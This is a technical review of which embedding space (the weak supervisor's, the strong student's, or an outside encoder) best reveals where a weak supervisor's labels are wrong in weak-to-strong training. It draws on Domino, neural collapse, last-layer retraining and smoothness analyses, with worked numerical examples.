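# Which model's embedding space shows where a weak supervisor's labels are wrong

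## The three candidate embedding spaces and how slice discovery uses them

Weak-to-strong training teaches a capable AI model, the strong student, from labels produced by a less capable model, the weak supervisor. Researchers study it because correct labels are scarce or expensive for many difficult tasks, and because it is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Some of the supervisor's labels are wrong, and the student may learn these mistakes. Someone who knew which kinds of input the supervisor mislabels could drop those labels or pay for better ones. Slice discovery is a family of methods for finding such kinds of input. Most of these methods start from an embedding, a numerical representation of each input computed by a model, and the user has to choose the model.

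Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, ran weak-to-strong training with public language models. They fine-tuned Qwen-1.5 0.5B on 8,000 correctly labelled examples of a task such as answering science questions. It then labelled up to 50,500 further examples to train Llama-3 8B, a model sixteen times its size. When a correct label cost ten times as much as a weak one and the budget could cover 256 to 512 correct labels, results were best with a mix of many weak labels and a few correct ones, called gold labels. The supervisor can label the same inputs as the gold labels, and wherever the two differ, the supervisor was wrong. In another of their experiments, the weak labels were 70.2 per cent accurate. At that rate, 300 gold labels would expose about 90 mistakes.

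The 90 need not be scattered at random. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse a supervisor whose training data contained few examples of one group. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cows on pasture and camels in the desert is least reliable when it labels cows on sand. Cows on sand are a slice, which is a group of inputs that share a recognisable attribute. Language models have similar patterns. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5 for one-word answers about geography. Its answers placed Montreal further north than London and Ulaanbaatar further north than Paris, which suggests that it tends to mistake cold cities for northern ones.

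An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes on the way to its answer, usually at its last hidden layer. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, the list has 1,024 entries. These numbers are coordinates that place each input at a point in a space, where inputs that the model processes in similar ways lie close together. Another model will arrange the same inputs differently, so a cow on sand may lie among the cows in one model's space and among the camels in another's. With a language model, the user must also choose which position in the text to take the embedding from, and the choice can matter a great deal. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network to predict from Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states whether the model's answers to chess puzzles were right. The network's AUC, the probability that it scores a correct answer higher than a wrong one (0.5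 is chance), was 0.96 with hidden states from the end of the answer and 0.74 with those from the end of the question.

### Embed, cluster, rank

In *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022), a slice discovery method takes a trained classifier and a set of examples with correct labels, and returns several slicing functions. Each function takes an input and its correct label, and outputs whether the example belongs to a certain group. The classifier must do clearly worse inside the group than outside it, and the group's members must share something that a person could name. The second condition is needed because a random handful of misclassified images has an error rate of 100 per cent but nothing in common, as *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson et al., 2022) points out. The classifier in this literature usually sorts images,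 and it corresponds to the weak supervisor.

Domino first embeds every example. For photographs it uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to place a picture and its description near each other. If the embedding is long, Domino compresses it to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

The second step is clustering. Ordinary clustering would group the images by appearance and ignore the errors. One could append the classifier's loss on each example to its embedding and cluster the result, but Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because one extra number drowns among the others. They fit an error-aware Gaussian mixture instead. It assumes that each example comes from one of several groups, and that each group has its own typical embeddings, correct labels and predictions. Fitting means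 choosing the groups so as to maximise

$$L=\sum_{i}\log\Big[\sum_{g}\pi_g\;N_g(z_i)\;q_g(y_i)^{\gamma}\;r_g(\hat y_i)^{\gamma}\Big]$$

The outer sum runs over the labelled examples $i$, and the inner sum runs over the groups $g$. The first factor, $\pi_g$, is the share of all examples that belong to group $g$. The second, $N_g$, is a bell-shaped distribution over the embedding $z_i$, with its own centre and its own spread along each dimension, and it is large when $z_i$ is near the centre. The third, $q_g$, is the frequency of the correct label $y_i$ within the group, and the fourth, $r_g$, is the frequency of the classifier's prediction $\hat y_i$ within the group. An example therefore fits a group well when the group contains inputs with similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same prediction. The fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating how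 strongly each example belongs to each group and re-estimating the groups from those memberships.

Labels and predictions are separate inputs because a method that uses only the loss cannot tell a false positive from a false negative. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* hypothesizes that modelling labels and predictions separately produces groups with a single type of error.

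The exponent $\gamma$ sets the weight of errors against appearance. Suppose the classifier wrongly predicts that a negative example is positive, and the example could belong to either of two groups of negatives. In group A, 90 per cent of the predictions are positive, and in group B, 10 per cent are. The fourth factor is then nine times as large for A as for B. With $\gamma$ at 10, the value used in the *Domino* experiments, the ratio becomes $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. The Gaussian factor can still outweigh this because it multiplies one term for each of 128 dimensions. If both groups have the same spread, the example need only be closer to B by about a third of a unit of squared standardised distance per dimension.

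At $\gamma=0$ the groups depend only on the embedding, not on the labels or predictions. At very large values the embedding hardly matters, and the groups approach the cells of the confusion matrix, the table of correct labels against predictions. So $\gamma$ also limits how much difference the choice of embedding can make. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise adjusting it by eye, lowering it when the groups look incoherent and raising it when they contain too few errors. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) criticises earlier methods for needing a hard-to-tune setting to obtain groups with uniform labels, and instead clusters examples by which training data influenced the predictions on them. Plumb and colleagues found that the results of many methods depended considerably on their settings, and a practitioner who does not yet know the true slices has no reference for tuning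 those settings.

The third step is to rank the groups. The mixture also produces groups on which the classifier does well, so Domino fits 25 groups and returns those in which the distribution of predictions differs most from the distribution of correct labels. A group made up half of false positives and half of false negatives scores zero because the two distributions are the same, even though every prediction is wrong. Domino makes such groups less likely by starting each group from a single cell of the confusion matrix. PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, ranks groups by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so a group with 30 errors in 100 examples, which scores 9, ranks above a group with 8 errors in 10, which scores 6.4.

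Domino's last step is to attach a phrase to each group. It subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class from the group's average embedding, then finds the phrase whose CLIP embedding best matches the result. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) keeps much of this scheme but subtracts the class average before clustering, to shift the embedding from the main object towards its surroundings. A vision-language model then describes a collage of each cluster in five words. *GH-ESD* (2025) instead uses a language model to help generate hypotheses about where a vision system fails, and statistical tests on the errors to decide which hypotheses to keep.

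### Three spaces to choose from

Nothing in the mixture depends on where the embedding $z_i$ comes from. In weak-to-strong training there are three candidates.

The supervisor's own features take the least extra compute to obtain. Uzunoğlu and colleagues note that the pass through the model that produces a weak label also produces the hidden state, so storing it during labelling adds almost no computation. The supervisor needs no further training, but the user needs access to its internals. An interface that returns only text doesn't give that access, and a human supervisor has no hidden states to read. The slice discovery methods that Plumb and colleagues compare most often use the model's own features, even though features that fail to separate two kinds of input may both cause an error and hide it.

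The student's features require access to the student's weights, which the people training it normally have. The extra computation is one pass of this larger model over every input to be embedded. That is trivial for 300 gold-labelled examples and noticeable for 50,000, though training will send the same inputs through the student anyway. Taking the features from the pretrained student requires no additional training, and may be better because a student already fine-tuned on weak labels may have absorbed the errors one wants to find. Liu and colleagues assume in their theory that the student's embedding has an advantage. In their model, the supervisor's embedding contains the coordinates that describe the animal, plus the same coordinates multiplied by each of several background coordinates. The student's embedding contains no more of these products than the supervisor's, so it partly separates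 animal from background. Whether this holds for any real pair of models would need to be measured.

An outside encoder, such as CLIP, requires no access to the inside of either model. Domino needs only the classifier's predictions, so it would work even with a supervisor that can only be queried. The compute needed to run the encoder depends on its own size, not on the size of the supervisor or student. However, it can be hard to find an encoder that suits the data. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to represent X-rays poorly, so they trained a CLIP-style model on 89,651 X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. For brain recordings, they trained another on 6,254 recordings paired with neurologists' reports. This option may not be available in a field that has neither a suitable encoder nor the paired text to train one.

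### Measuring success

To compare embeddings, researchers need to know which slice a classifier fails on, so they often train one to fail on a slice they have chosen, called a planted slice. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues selected photographs of celebrities so that wearing glasses correlated with wearing a necktie at 0.8, then trained a classifier to detect neckties. It recognised the absence of a tie 99.1 per cent of the time overall, but only about half the time among people with glasses. They then ran Domino without giving it any information about the glasses.

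The benchmark uses precision-at-10. A method scores every example for how strongly it belongs to a returned group, and precision-at-10 is the share of the ten highest-scoring examples that are in the planted slice. In the necktie case, all ten showed a person with glasses and no tie. The measure is lenient because ten correct examples give a perfect score even if the slice has a thousand members, and because the benchmark counts only the best of the returned groups, so spurious groups don't lower the score.

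Plumb and colleagues use a stricter pair of measures. A returned group belongs to a planted slice if at least a fraction $\lambda_p$ of the group lies within the slice. A slice is covered if the groups that belong to it together contain at least a fraction $\lambda_r$ of its members. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices that are covered. The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no planted slice, counting only the top-ranked groups needed to reach the discovery rate. Both thresholds are 0.8 for synthetic images and 0.5 for photographs, where the task is harder.

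Suppose a classifier has two planted slices of 100 images each, and a method returns three non-overlapping groups. The first group has 60 images, 30 of them from slice two. The second has 50, all from slice one, and the third has 45, of which 40 are from slice one. At thresholds of 0.8, the second and third groups together cover 90 per cent of slice one, and the first group belongs to neither slice. The discovery rate is therefore one half and the false discovery rate one third. At thresholds of 0.5, the first group belongs to slice two, so the false discovery rate falls to zero, but slice two is still counted as missed because only 30 of its 100 images were found. Computing the false discovery rate requires a complete list of the slices on which a classifier fails, so Plumb and colleagues could compute it only for synthetic images.

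### Describing a slice and flagging new inputs

All these measures apply to examples whose correct labels the method already has. Domino's slicing functions take the correct label as an input, and the code in Eyuboglu and colleagues' walkthrough passes it in both when fitting the mixture and when assigning examples to groups. The output describes a slice of the gold-labelled examples, such as people with glasses and no tie. In weak-to-strong training, one usually also wants to find which of the 50,000 inputs with only a weak label are probably labelled wrong.

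An embedding space may be excellent for describing errors but poor for flagging them. For description, the gold label shows which predictions are errors, and the embedding only has to bring similar errors together. Flagging has to work without a gold label. One can drop the third factor of the mixture and assign a new photograph by its embedding and prediction alone, but when the classifier predicts a tie for people with glasses, some of them really are wearing one, and only the embedding can separate these correct predictions from the errors.

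A method can also flag errors without finding groups that anyone can name. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a network on labelled examples to estimate, from the supervisor's hidden state, the probability that a weak label is correct. The network then scores unlabelled inputs. On chess puzzles, its AUC was 0.76 after 100 labelled examples and 0.84 after 1,000, so a few hundred gold labels are enough to train a useful but unreliable flag in that setting.

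Finding more members of an already defined slice lies between the two tasks. Zhang and colleagues tried this on online comments, using hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B. With slice labels for 250 of 12,504 comments, chosen because their classifier was least certain about them, they identified members of a slice called "disagree" with 85.8 per cent accuracy. However, accuracy overstates how well a classifier finds members when most comments lie outside the slice, and a simpler classifier's results on the same slice hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Slices defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, perhaps because their members share vocabulary.

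A shortage of gold labels also makes description harder. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran their experiments on tens of thousands of labelled examples. If 300 gold labels are spread over 25 groups, each group has only 12 examples for estimating the 128 coordinates of its centre and 128 spreads. The gap is smaller when measured in errors, because weak supervisors err often. The car detector in the same walkthrough made 155 mistakes on 50,000 images, while 300 gold labels would reveal about 90 mistakes by a weak supervisor with 70 per cent accuracy. Even so, anyone working with 300 gold labels would need fewer groups and an embedding with fewer dimensions.

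If a slice's description is used as a rule for flagging labels, its apparent error rate is biased because the search selected examples for their errors. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right on 90 per cent of photographs of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors may return only the misclassified 10 per cent, leading the user to conclude that the classifier always fails on such photographs. Discarding every weak label on zebras with people would then throw away nine correct labels for each wrong one. Measuring the error rate on gold-labelled examples not used in the search avoids this bias, but setting some aside from a total of 300 leaves even fewer for finding the slice.

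## What a model's own features can reveal about its errors

The last layer of a neural classifier receives only an input's embedding, so two inputs with the same embedding get the same prediction. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) use this fact to argue for searching a model's own features for subgroups where it makes more errors. If two subgroups of a class had the same distribution in feature space, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. When its accuracy differs, the features must separate the subgroups to some degree, so a search through them may find the subgroup with more errors. Sohoni and colleagues found such subgroups by clustering the features of image classifiers.

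The argument also yields a bound. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of the embeddings of two groups with the same true class, say cows on grass and cows on sand. Let $A$ be the region of the space in which the last layer answers "cow". The accuracy on each group is the share of its embeddings that fall in $A$. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between their shares in any one region, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Since $A$ is one of these regions,

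$$|\mathrm{acc}_P-\mathrm{acc}_Q|=|P(A)-Q(A)|\;\le\;\max_R|P(R)-Q(R)|=\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Sohoni and colleagues illustrate the effect with a classifier that is 90 per cent accurate on one group of images and 60 per cent accurate on another. With 100 images from each group, the first group makes up 60 per cent of the correctly classified images (90 of 150), and the second makes up 80 per cent of the errors (40 of 50). Guessing that every correctly classified image belongs to the first group and every misclassified one to the second would be right for 130 of the 200 images, or 65 per cent.

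If the total variation (TV) distance between two equally large groups is 0.3, the best possible guess about which group an example belongs to is right 65% of the time, because that probability is $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. An accuracy gap therefore guarantees only as much separation between the groups as comparing predictions with gold labels already shows. Whether the features separate the groups further depends on the model.

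### An example with cows and camels

The bound holds only for groups with the same true class. A classifier can be perfect on one class and always wrong on another even when their embeddings coincide. For example, suppose a weak supervisor's features record only the background, and it labels every animal on grass a cow and every animal on sand a camel. Cows and camels on grass then have the same embeddings, but only the cows are labelled correctly. Sohoni and colleagues show how training can lead towards such a model. In their simplest case, a linear classifier's accuracy on rare subgroups approaches zero as their share of the data does, because rare examples hardly affect the average loss.

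The supervisor labels 1,000 images. The last three columns of the table give its error rate among images that have the same embedding. The first of these columns uses the supervisor's own embedding space, the second uses that space but compares only images of the same true class, as given by gold labels, and the third uses the embedding space of an encoder that records both background and shape.

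| Group | Images | Weak label | Own features | Own features, one true class | Background and shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | cow | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | camel | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | camel | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | cow | 5% | 100% | 100% |

An error region is a part of the embedding space where the supervisor is wrong much more often than elsewhere. Without gold labels, the supervisor's own space contains no such region, because its error rate is 5 per cent on both backgrounds. Within the true class "cow", however, it gets every image on sand wrong and every image on grass right. Its own features can therefore describe these errors perfectly when the true class is known, but cannot be used to flag the errors without gold labels.

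This difference affects how many corrections someone has to pay for. A user guided only by the model's own features would have to check all 1,000 images to fix the 50 wrong labels. The encoder that records shape places the wrong labels in two groups of their own, regardless of what the user knows about their true class. A random sample of 300 gold labels would contain seven or eight images from each group, enough to notice that the supervisor is always wrong there. The user could then correct the rest of both groups without paying for more labels.

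An encoder that records only shape would also show an error rate of 5 per cent everywhere, because 25 of the 500 cows and 25 of the 500 camels have wrong labels. But the user also has the weak label for every input, and every animal with the shape of a cow and the weak label "camel" is an error. An encoder should therefore be judged together with the weak label.

### What a richer embedding adds

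A general rule lies behind the example. Let $U$ be the supervisor's own features and $V$ a richer embedding from which one could compute $U$. Let $r_U$ be the supervisor's error rate among inputs with the same own features, and $r_V$ its error rate among inputs with the same richer embedding. The law of total variance then gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_V)=\mathrm{Var}(r_U)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r_V\mid U)\big]$$

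The final term is the variation in error rate among inputs that the model's own features cannot tell apart. It is never negative, so a richer embedding spreads the error rates at least as widely as the model's own features do. A wide spread means the errors are concentrated in some places. When 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, the variance of the error rate is at most $0.05\times0.95=0.0475$. In the cow example, the variance is 0 for the model's own features and reaches this maximum for the encoder that records background and shape.

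The rule applies only if the richer embedding contains everything in the supervisor's features. An outside encoder may be better in most respects and still lack something that causes the supervisor's errors. For example, an X-ray classifier may rely on a scanner's mark in the corner of the image, which an encoder trained on captions may ignore. Joining the two embeddings into one longer vector guarantees that all of the supervisor's features are included, though the extra dimensions make clustering harder. The rule also describes true error rates, which a user with 300 gold labels can only estimate.

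### Own features and confidence

A supervisor usually reports a confidence with each label and computes that confidence from its features. If the confidence equals the share of correct labels at every point of the feature space, inputs with equal confidence have equal error rates, so clusters in the supervisor's own space can differ in error rate only to the extent that they differ in confidence. A user without gold labels for those inputs could then learn no more about the errors from the clusters than from the confidence. The supervisor in the cow example meets this condition if it reports 95 per cent confidence for every image.

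Ordinary calibration is weaker. It requires only that, say, 60 per cent of predictions made with 60 per cent confidence are correct. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give the example of a cancer test that assigns a risk of 0.6 to a group of patients, 60 per cent of whom have cancer. The group could still consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20 per cent do. They call the resulting loss the grouping loss and apply the law of total variance within each level of confidence. Dividing the feature space into regions captures the variation in accuracy between regions but not within them.

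We should expect little such variation on data like the training data. When a logistic last layer reaches the minimum of its training loss without regularisation, the differences between labels and predicted probabilities sum to zero when weighted by any one feature. No linear function of the features can then predict these differences on the training data, because training would already have built it into the last layer. This need not hold on a different kind of data.

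Perez-Lebel and colleagues found this pattern when they tested 15 vision models trained on ImageNet photographs on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object. They grouped the images by confidence and used a decision tree on the features of the next-to-last layer to divide each group into regions. They fitted the tree on half of the labelled images and measured accuracy in each region on the other half. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss. One ConvNeXt network was well calibrated after adjustment, but it was far too confident in one part of the space and not confident enough in another. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

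They got the same result with a language model, BART Large, which they fine-tuned to recognise five of the ten topics in a collection of online questions. Accuracy at a given confidence varied across the feature space for the five unfamiliar topics, but they found no evidence that it did for the five familiar ones. A tree can miss complicated regions, so the method gives only a lower bound on this variation and cannot rule out that it also occurs on familiar data.

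In the weak-to-strong experiments of Mallen and Belrose, the supervisor learned from correct labels for the same task it later labeled. The supervisor's own features would probably add little to a calibrated confidence there, and in some experiments on naturally occurring subgroups, a classifier's own features mostly mirrored its confidence. They are more useful when the supervisor labels inputs unlike those it learned from, such as harder questions. This case also matters most for supervising systems more capable than the supervisor.

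### How distinctions go missing

A supervisor's features may lack a distinction because the supervisor never learned it. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a model trained to discriminate between classes can discard much of its input when a spurious correlation is enough to do well on the training data. Inputs that differ only in the discarded information then share an embedding, which researchers call feature collapse. According to *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), a feature extractor trained without constraints can map unfamiliar inputs to the same location as familiar ones, and the model is then highly confident about both. For example, a supervisor that was never trained on llamas might place them among the camels and label them with full confidence, and then neither its confidence nor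 a search of its features would reveal the error.

Training can also remove a distinction that the features once contained. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that kept training after they had stopped making errors on the training set. The embeddings of each class drew closer and closer to the class average. This is part of a phenomenon called neural collapse, and researchers measure it with

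$$\mathrm{NC}_1=\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the embeddings around their class averages, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class averages, and $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. The value falls towards zero as the variation within classes becomes small compared with the variation between them. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects the measure to feature collapse, since a low value means that a network maps inputs of the same class to similar or even identical features. If the collapse were total, all cows would lie at a single point, and no method could find the cows on sand even with gold labels.

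Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested how well a network's features preserve distinctions missing from its training labels. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship". A network trained on the five merged labels showed the usual signs of neural collapse, but its features within each merged class still formed two clusters, one for each original class. A linear classifier trained on ten labels recovered by clustering reached over 93 per cent accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about the same as a network of this type trained on the original ten labels. The clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data.

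This is encouraging for using a model's own features, because the network was equally good at both halves of each pair and nothing in its training required it to separate them. But an airplane looks very different from a dog, and a subtler distinction, such as one between two kinds of argument in a text, might not be preserved as well.

Neural collapse is also mainly a property of training examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a network collapsed on its CIFAR-10 training images but not on test images, although Yang and colleagues cite another study in which the collapse did extend to test examples. A weak supervisor mostly labels inputs that it didn't train on, so the features of new inputs matter more here. The gold-labeled examples that the supervisor trained on are a poor basis for finding its errors, because it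 may make no mistakes on them and its features may be more collapsed there than elsewhere.

### What retraining the last layer shows

In the cow example, the supervisor's features contained no trace of the animal. Real classifiers that rely on backgrounds seem to keep some information about the object in their features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) with Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The background doesn't match the bird in 240 of the 4,795 training images, or 5 per cent, as in the cow example. An ordinary network got 74.9 per cent right in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Kirichenko and colleagues then kept its other layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set in which the four combinations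 were equally common. Accuracy in the worst combination rose to 92.9 per cent.

Accuracy in the worst group rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the men were blond. The gains were smaller for BERT, a language model, whose accuracy in the worst group rose from 65.9 to 74.7 per cent in classifying whether one sentence contradicts another, and from 55.6 to 70.1 per cent in detecting toxic comments.

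A new last layer can use only what the features contain, so the features must already have contained information about the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found further evidence of this in a network trained on Waterbirds images with no mismatched backgrounds. It scored only 38.4 per cent on the worst combination of bird and background, but when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it recognised at least 94 per cent of each kind of bird.

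To find the limits of this, they built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture below, and trained networks on data in which the digit always matched the correct answer. When digit and picture disagreed, the networks followed the digit and were always wrong. A new classifier trained on the same features could still recognise the lower picture well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. If even a hundredth of the training images broke the correlation, the new classifier could recognise cars and trucks too. So the features seem most likely to lack a distinction altogether when it is hard to learn and the supervisor's training data never required it.

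Retraining alone does not find unknown errors. Kirichenko and colleagues had to know which images belonged to which combination to balance the set, and someone looking for an unknown slice cannot do this. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, concluded that retraining works mainly because the held-out data are better balanced between groups, rather than because it counteracts neural collapse, as they had first suspected. On medical images, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining can help the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

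Retraining also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by how common each combination was in training, from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent. On a pool of inputs with the same mix as the training data, the retrained network would produce more wrong labels than the original. The original last layer's reliance on backgrounds was likely to help on such a pool, which is consistent with the argument about calibration.

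### Information and geometry

Clustering may miss a distinction that a trained classifier can read from an embedding. Suppose an embedding has 500 dimensions, each with independent random variation of standard deviation 1, and the members of a slice are shifted by 3 in one dimension. A linear probe, a classifier that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the features, can use that dimension alone. With the threshold halfway, at 1.5, it correctly classifies about 93 per cent of each group, the slice and the other inputs.

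Clustering depends on the distances between points. The squared distance between two points from the same group averages 1,000, because each of the 500 dimensions contributes 2. For points from different groups, it averages 1,009. The standard deviation in both cases is about 63, so the slice shifts the distances by about a seventh of a standard deviation. A random pair from different groups is further apart than a random pair from the same group only about 54 per cent of the time. K-means or a nearest-neighbour search would hardly detect the slice, even though the embedding contains the information.

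Compressing the embedding first, as Domino does with principal component analysis, may not help. If the slice makes up 5 per cent of the inputs, it raises the variance along its dimension from 1 to about 1.4. But with only 300 examples in 500 dimensions, random variation alone produces directions with an apparent variance of around 5. The dimensions of real embeddings are correlated and differ in scale, so the problem may be milder or worse than in this calculation.

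The probe reaches 93 per cent accuracy only if the relevant dimension is already known. A probe that estimates the direction from the averages of 150 labelled members of the slice and 150 other inputs would reach about 87 per cent. When errors are rare, many of the flagged inputs are also false alarms. Suppose a probe could tell cows from camels with 93 per cent accuracy in the supervisor's own space. Of the 500 images on sand, it would correctly flag 23 of the 25 cows but also wrongly flag about 33 of the 475 camels. The error rate would be 41 per cent among the flagged images, compared with 5 per cent among all the images on sand.

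The best measure of distance depends on what one is looking for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that even when the features contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, the best distance depends on those inputs, which the user hasn't seen. The same problem arises with an unknown slice. Yang and colleagues found their hidden classes only by looking at one merged class at a time, because the differences within a class were tiny compared with those between classes. Sohoni and colleagues report that standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. These small clusters were often the ones with many errors. They got better results by compressing the features with UMAP, a method that tries to preserve each point's neighbours, and by splitting the data into more clusters than seemed necessary.

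A user with gold labels for known members of a slice can get more out of an embedding than one who has to discover the slice by clustering, because clustering also requires the slice to account for a good part of the distances between examples.

### Smoothness as a criterion for choosing an embedding

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Shoring Up the Foundations*, propose a property that makes an embedding useful for this purpose. They combine several weak sources of labels, mostly short hand-written rules, and use k-means clusters in an embedding space to estimate how accurate each source is in different places. This works well if the relevant probabilities change little between neighbouring points. For a single weak supervisor, let $e(x)$ be the probability that its label for input $x$ is wrong, $f(x)$ the embedding of $x$, and $\rho$ the distance in the embedding space. The error rate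 is smooth with constant $K$ if, for any two inputs,

$$|e(x)-e(x')|\le K\,\rho\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

A cluster's average error rate then differs from any member's error rate by at most $K$ times the cluster's diameter. With a lower $K$, larger clusters are still accurate. Values of $K$ can be compared only when distances are on the same scale, since doubling all distances halves $K$. No value of $K$ is large enough for the supervisor's own features in the cow example, because a cow on sand and a camel on sand share a point but have error rates of 1 and 0.

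Larger clusters are useful because gold labels are scarce. Chen and colleagues prove that the bias of their estimates is at most proportional to the average cluster diameter and to the smoothness constants, and that the variance grows with the ratio of clusters to examples. With 300 gold labels and an overall error rate of 30 per cent, the standard error of each cluster's error rate would be 13 percentage points for 25 equal clusters and 6 points for 5. A smoother embedding lets the user work with fewer, larger clusters.

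In their experiments, smoother embeddings gave better results. To find basketball videos, they compared CLIP with two other image networks and with raw pixels, and CLIP was both the smoothest and the most successful. To find married couples in news articles, they used embeddings from GPT-3 and tried adding a question about the two people to each sentence. Putting the question at the end gave the smoothest embedding and the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The score was 52.2, compared with 50.2 with the question at the beginning and 48.5 without it. Without the question, a sentence that mentioned several people had the same embedding for each pair, whether or not the pair was married. Estimating accuracy separately in each cluster contributed little, however. Leaving it out lowered scores by between 0 and 2.2 points on the six tasks they studied.

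These experiments measured the smoothness of the correct labels, not of the sources' errors. Chen and colleagues expect a source's accuracy to vary across the embedding space, but they set the smoothness constant for the sources' votes to zero because their sources were "unimodal", which presumably means that each source gives only one label whenever it doesn't abstain. That reasoning doesn't apply to a weak supervisor that gives more than one label. An embedding can be smooth for correct labels but not for errors. For example, the encoder that records only shape separates cows from camels perfectly, yet each of its two groups mixes right and wrong weak labels. This difference disappears when we compare only inputs with the same weak label. Among images labelled "camel", a label is wrong exactly when the animal is a cow, so an embedding that is smooth for the correct label is also smooth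 for errors.

A user could run this test on all three candidate spaces with the gold labels at hand. For each gold-labelled input, the user finds the nearest other gold-labelled input with the same weak label, then counts how often the supervisor is right on one and wrong on the other. If the supervisor is wrong 30 per cent of the time whichever label it gives, this would happen in about 42 per cent of pairs with an uninformative embedding. With 300 gold labels, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to recognise an embedding that is much better than chance but not to rank two that differ by only a few points.

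## Planted slices in photographs, X-rays and brain recordings

In their *Domino* experiments, Eyuboglu and colleagues planted slices in three kinds of data and searched for them in several embedding spaces, using the same mixture model each time. On photographs, with real trained classifiers, two outside encoders beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 percentage points. The advantage was much smaller for one of the three types of planted slice.

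### Building 1,235 settings

Each setting consists of a labelled dataset, a classifier trained on it, and at least one slice of the data on which the classifier is expected to do badly. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 984 settings from photographs, 221 from chest X-rays and 30 from EEG recordings of brain activity. The photographs came from CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits labelled with 40 attributes, and from ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories form a hierarchy. In the EEG settings, the classifier had to detect seizures in 12-second recordings.

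They surveyed published reports of classifiers failing on particular groups, then chose three types of slice, each with an adjustable strength. A rare slice is a subclass that makes up 1 to 10 per cent of its class. For example, in one setting from dcbench, the benchmark's public release, a classifier must recognise food. ImageNet's hierarchy counts hay as food, and the slice consists of photographs of hay at a strength of 1.7 per cent. The classifier may never learn to recognise such a small group.

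A correlation slice comes from selecting the data so that the label goes with some other attribute. The slice contains the inputs where the two disagree, such as people who wear glasses but no necktie. To reach a correlation of $\alpha$ in a large dataset of $n$ images, the number with both the label and the attribute must be

$$n_{\text{both}}=\frac{n_y\,n_c}{n}+\alpha\,n\,s_y\,s_c$$

where $n_y$ images have the label, $n_c$ have the attribute, and $s_y$ and $s_c$ are the standard deviations of the two. Suppose half of 10,000 people wear a necktie and half wear glasses, so that both standard deviations are 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, 4,500 people wear both, 4,500 wear neither, and only 1,000 wear one without the other. At 0.2, the weakest setting in the benchmark, the last number is 4,000, and a classifier gains little by looking at glasses.

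In a noisy-label slice, the labels of one subclass are wrong with a probability between 1 and 30 per cent. This can happen when annotators from one country label another country's street signs, or when a labelling rule works for only one type of medical scanner.

| Slice type | Strength | Photographs | X-rays | Brain recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1–10% of the class | 177 | 15 | 10 |
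| Correlation | correlation of 0.2–0.8 | 520 | 176 | 10 |
| Noisy label | 1–30% wrong labels | 287 | 30 | 10 |

Correlation slices make up 57 per cent of the settings, so an average over all settings mostly reflects this type.

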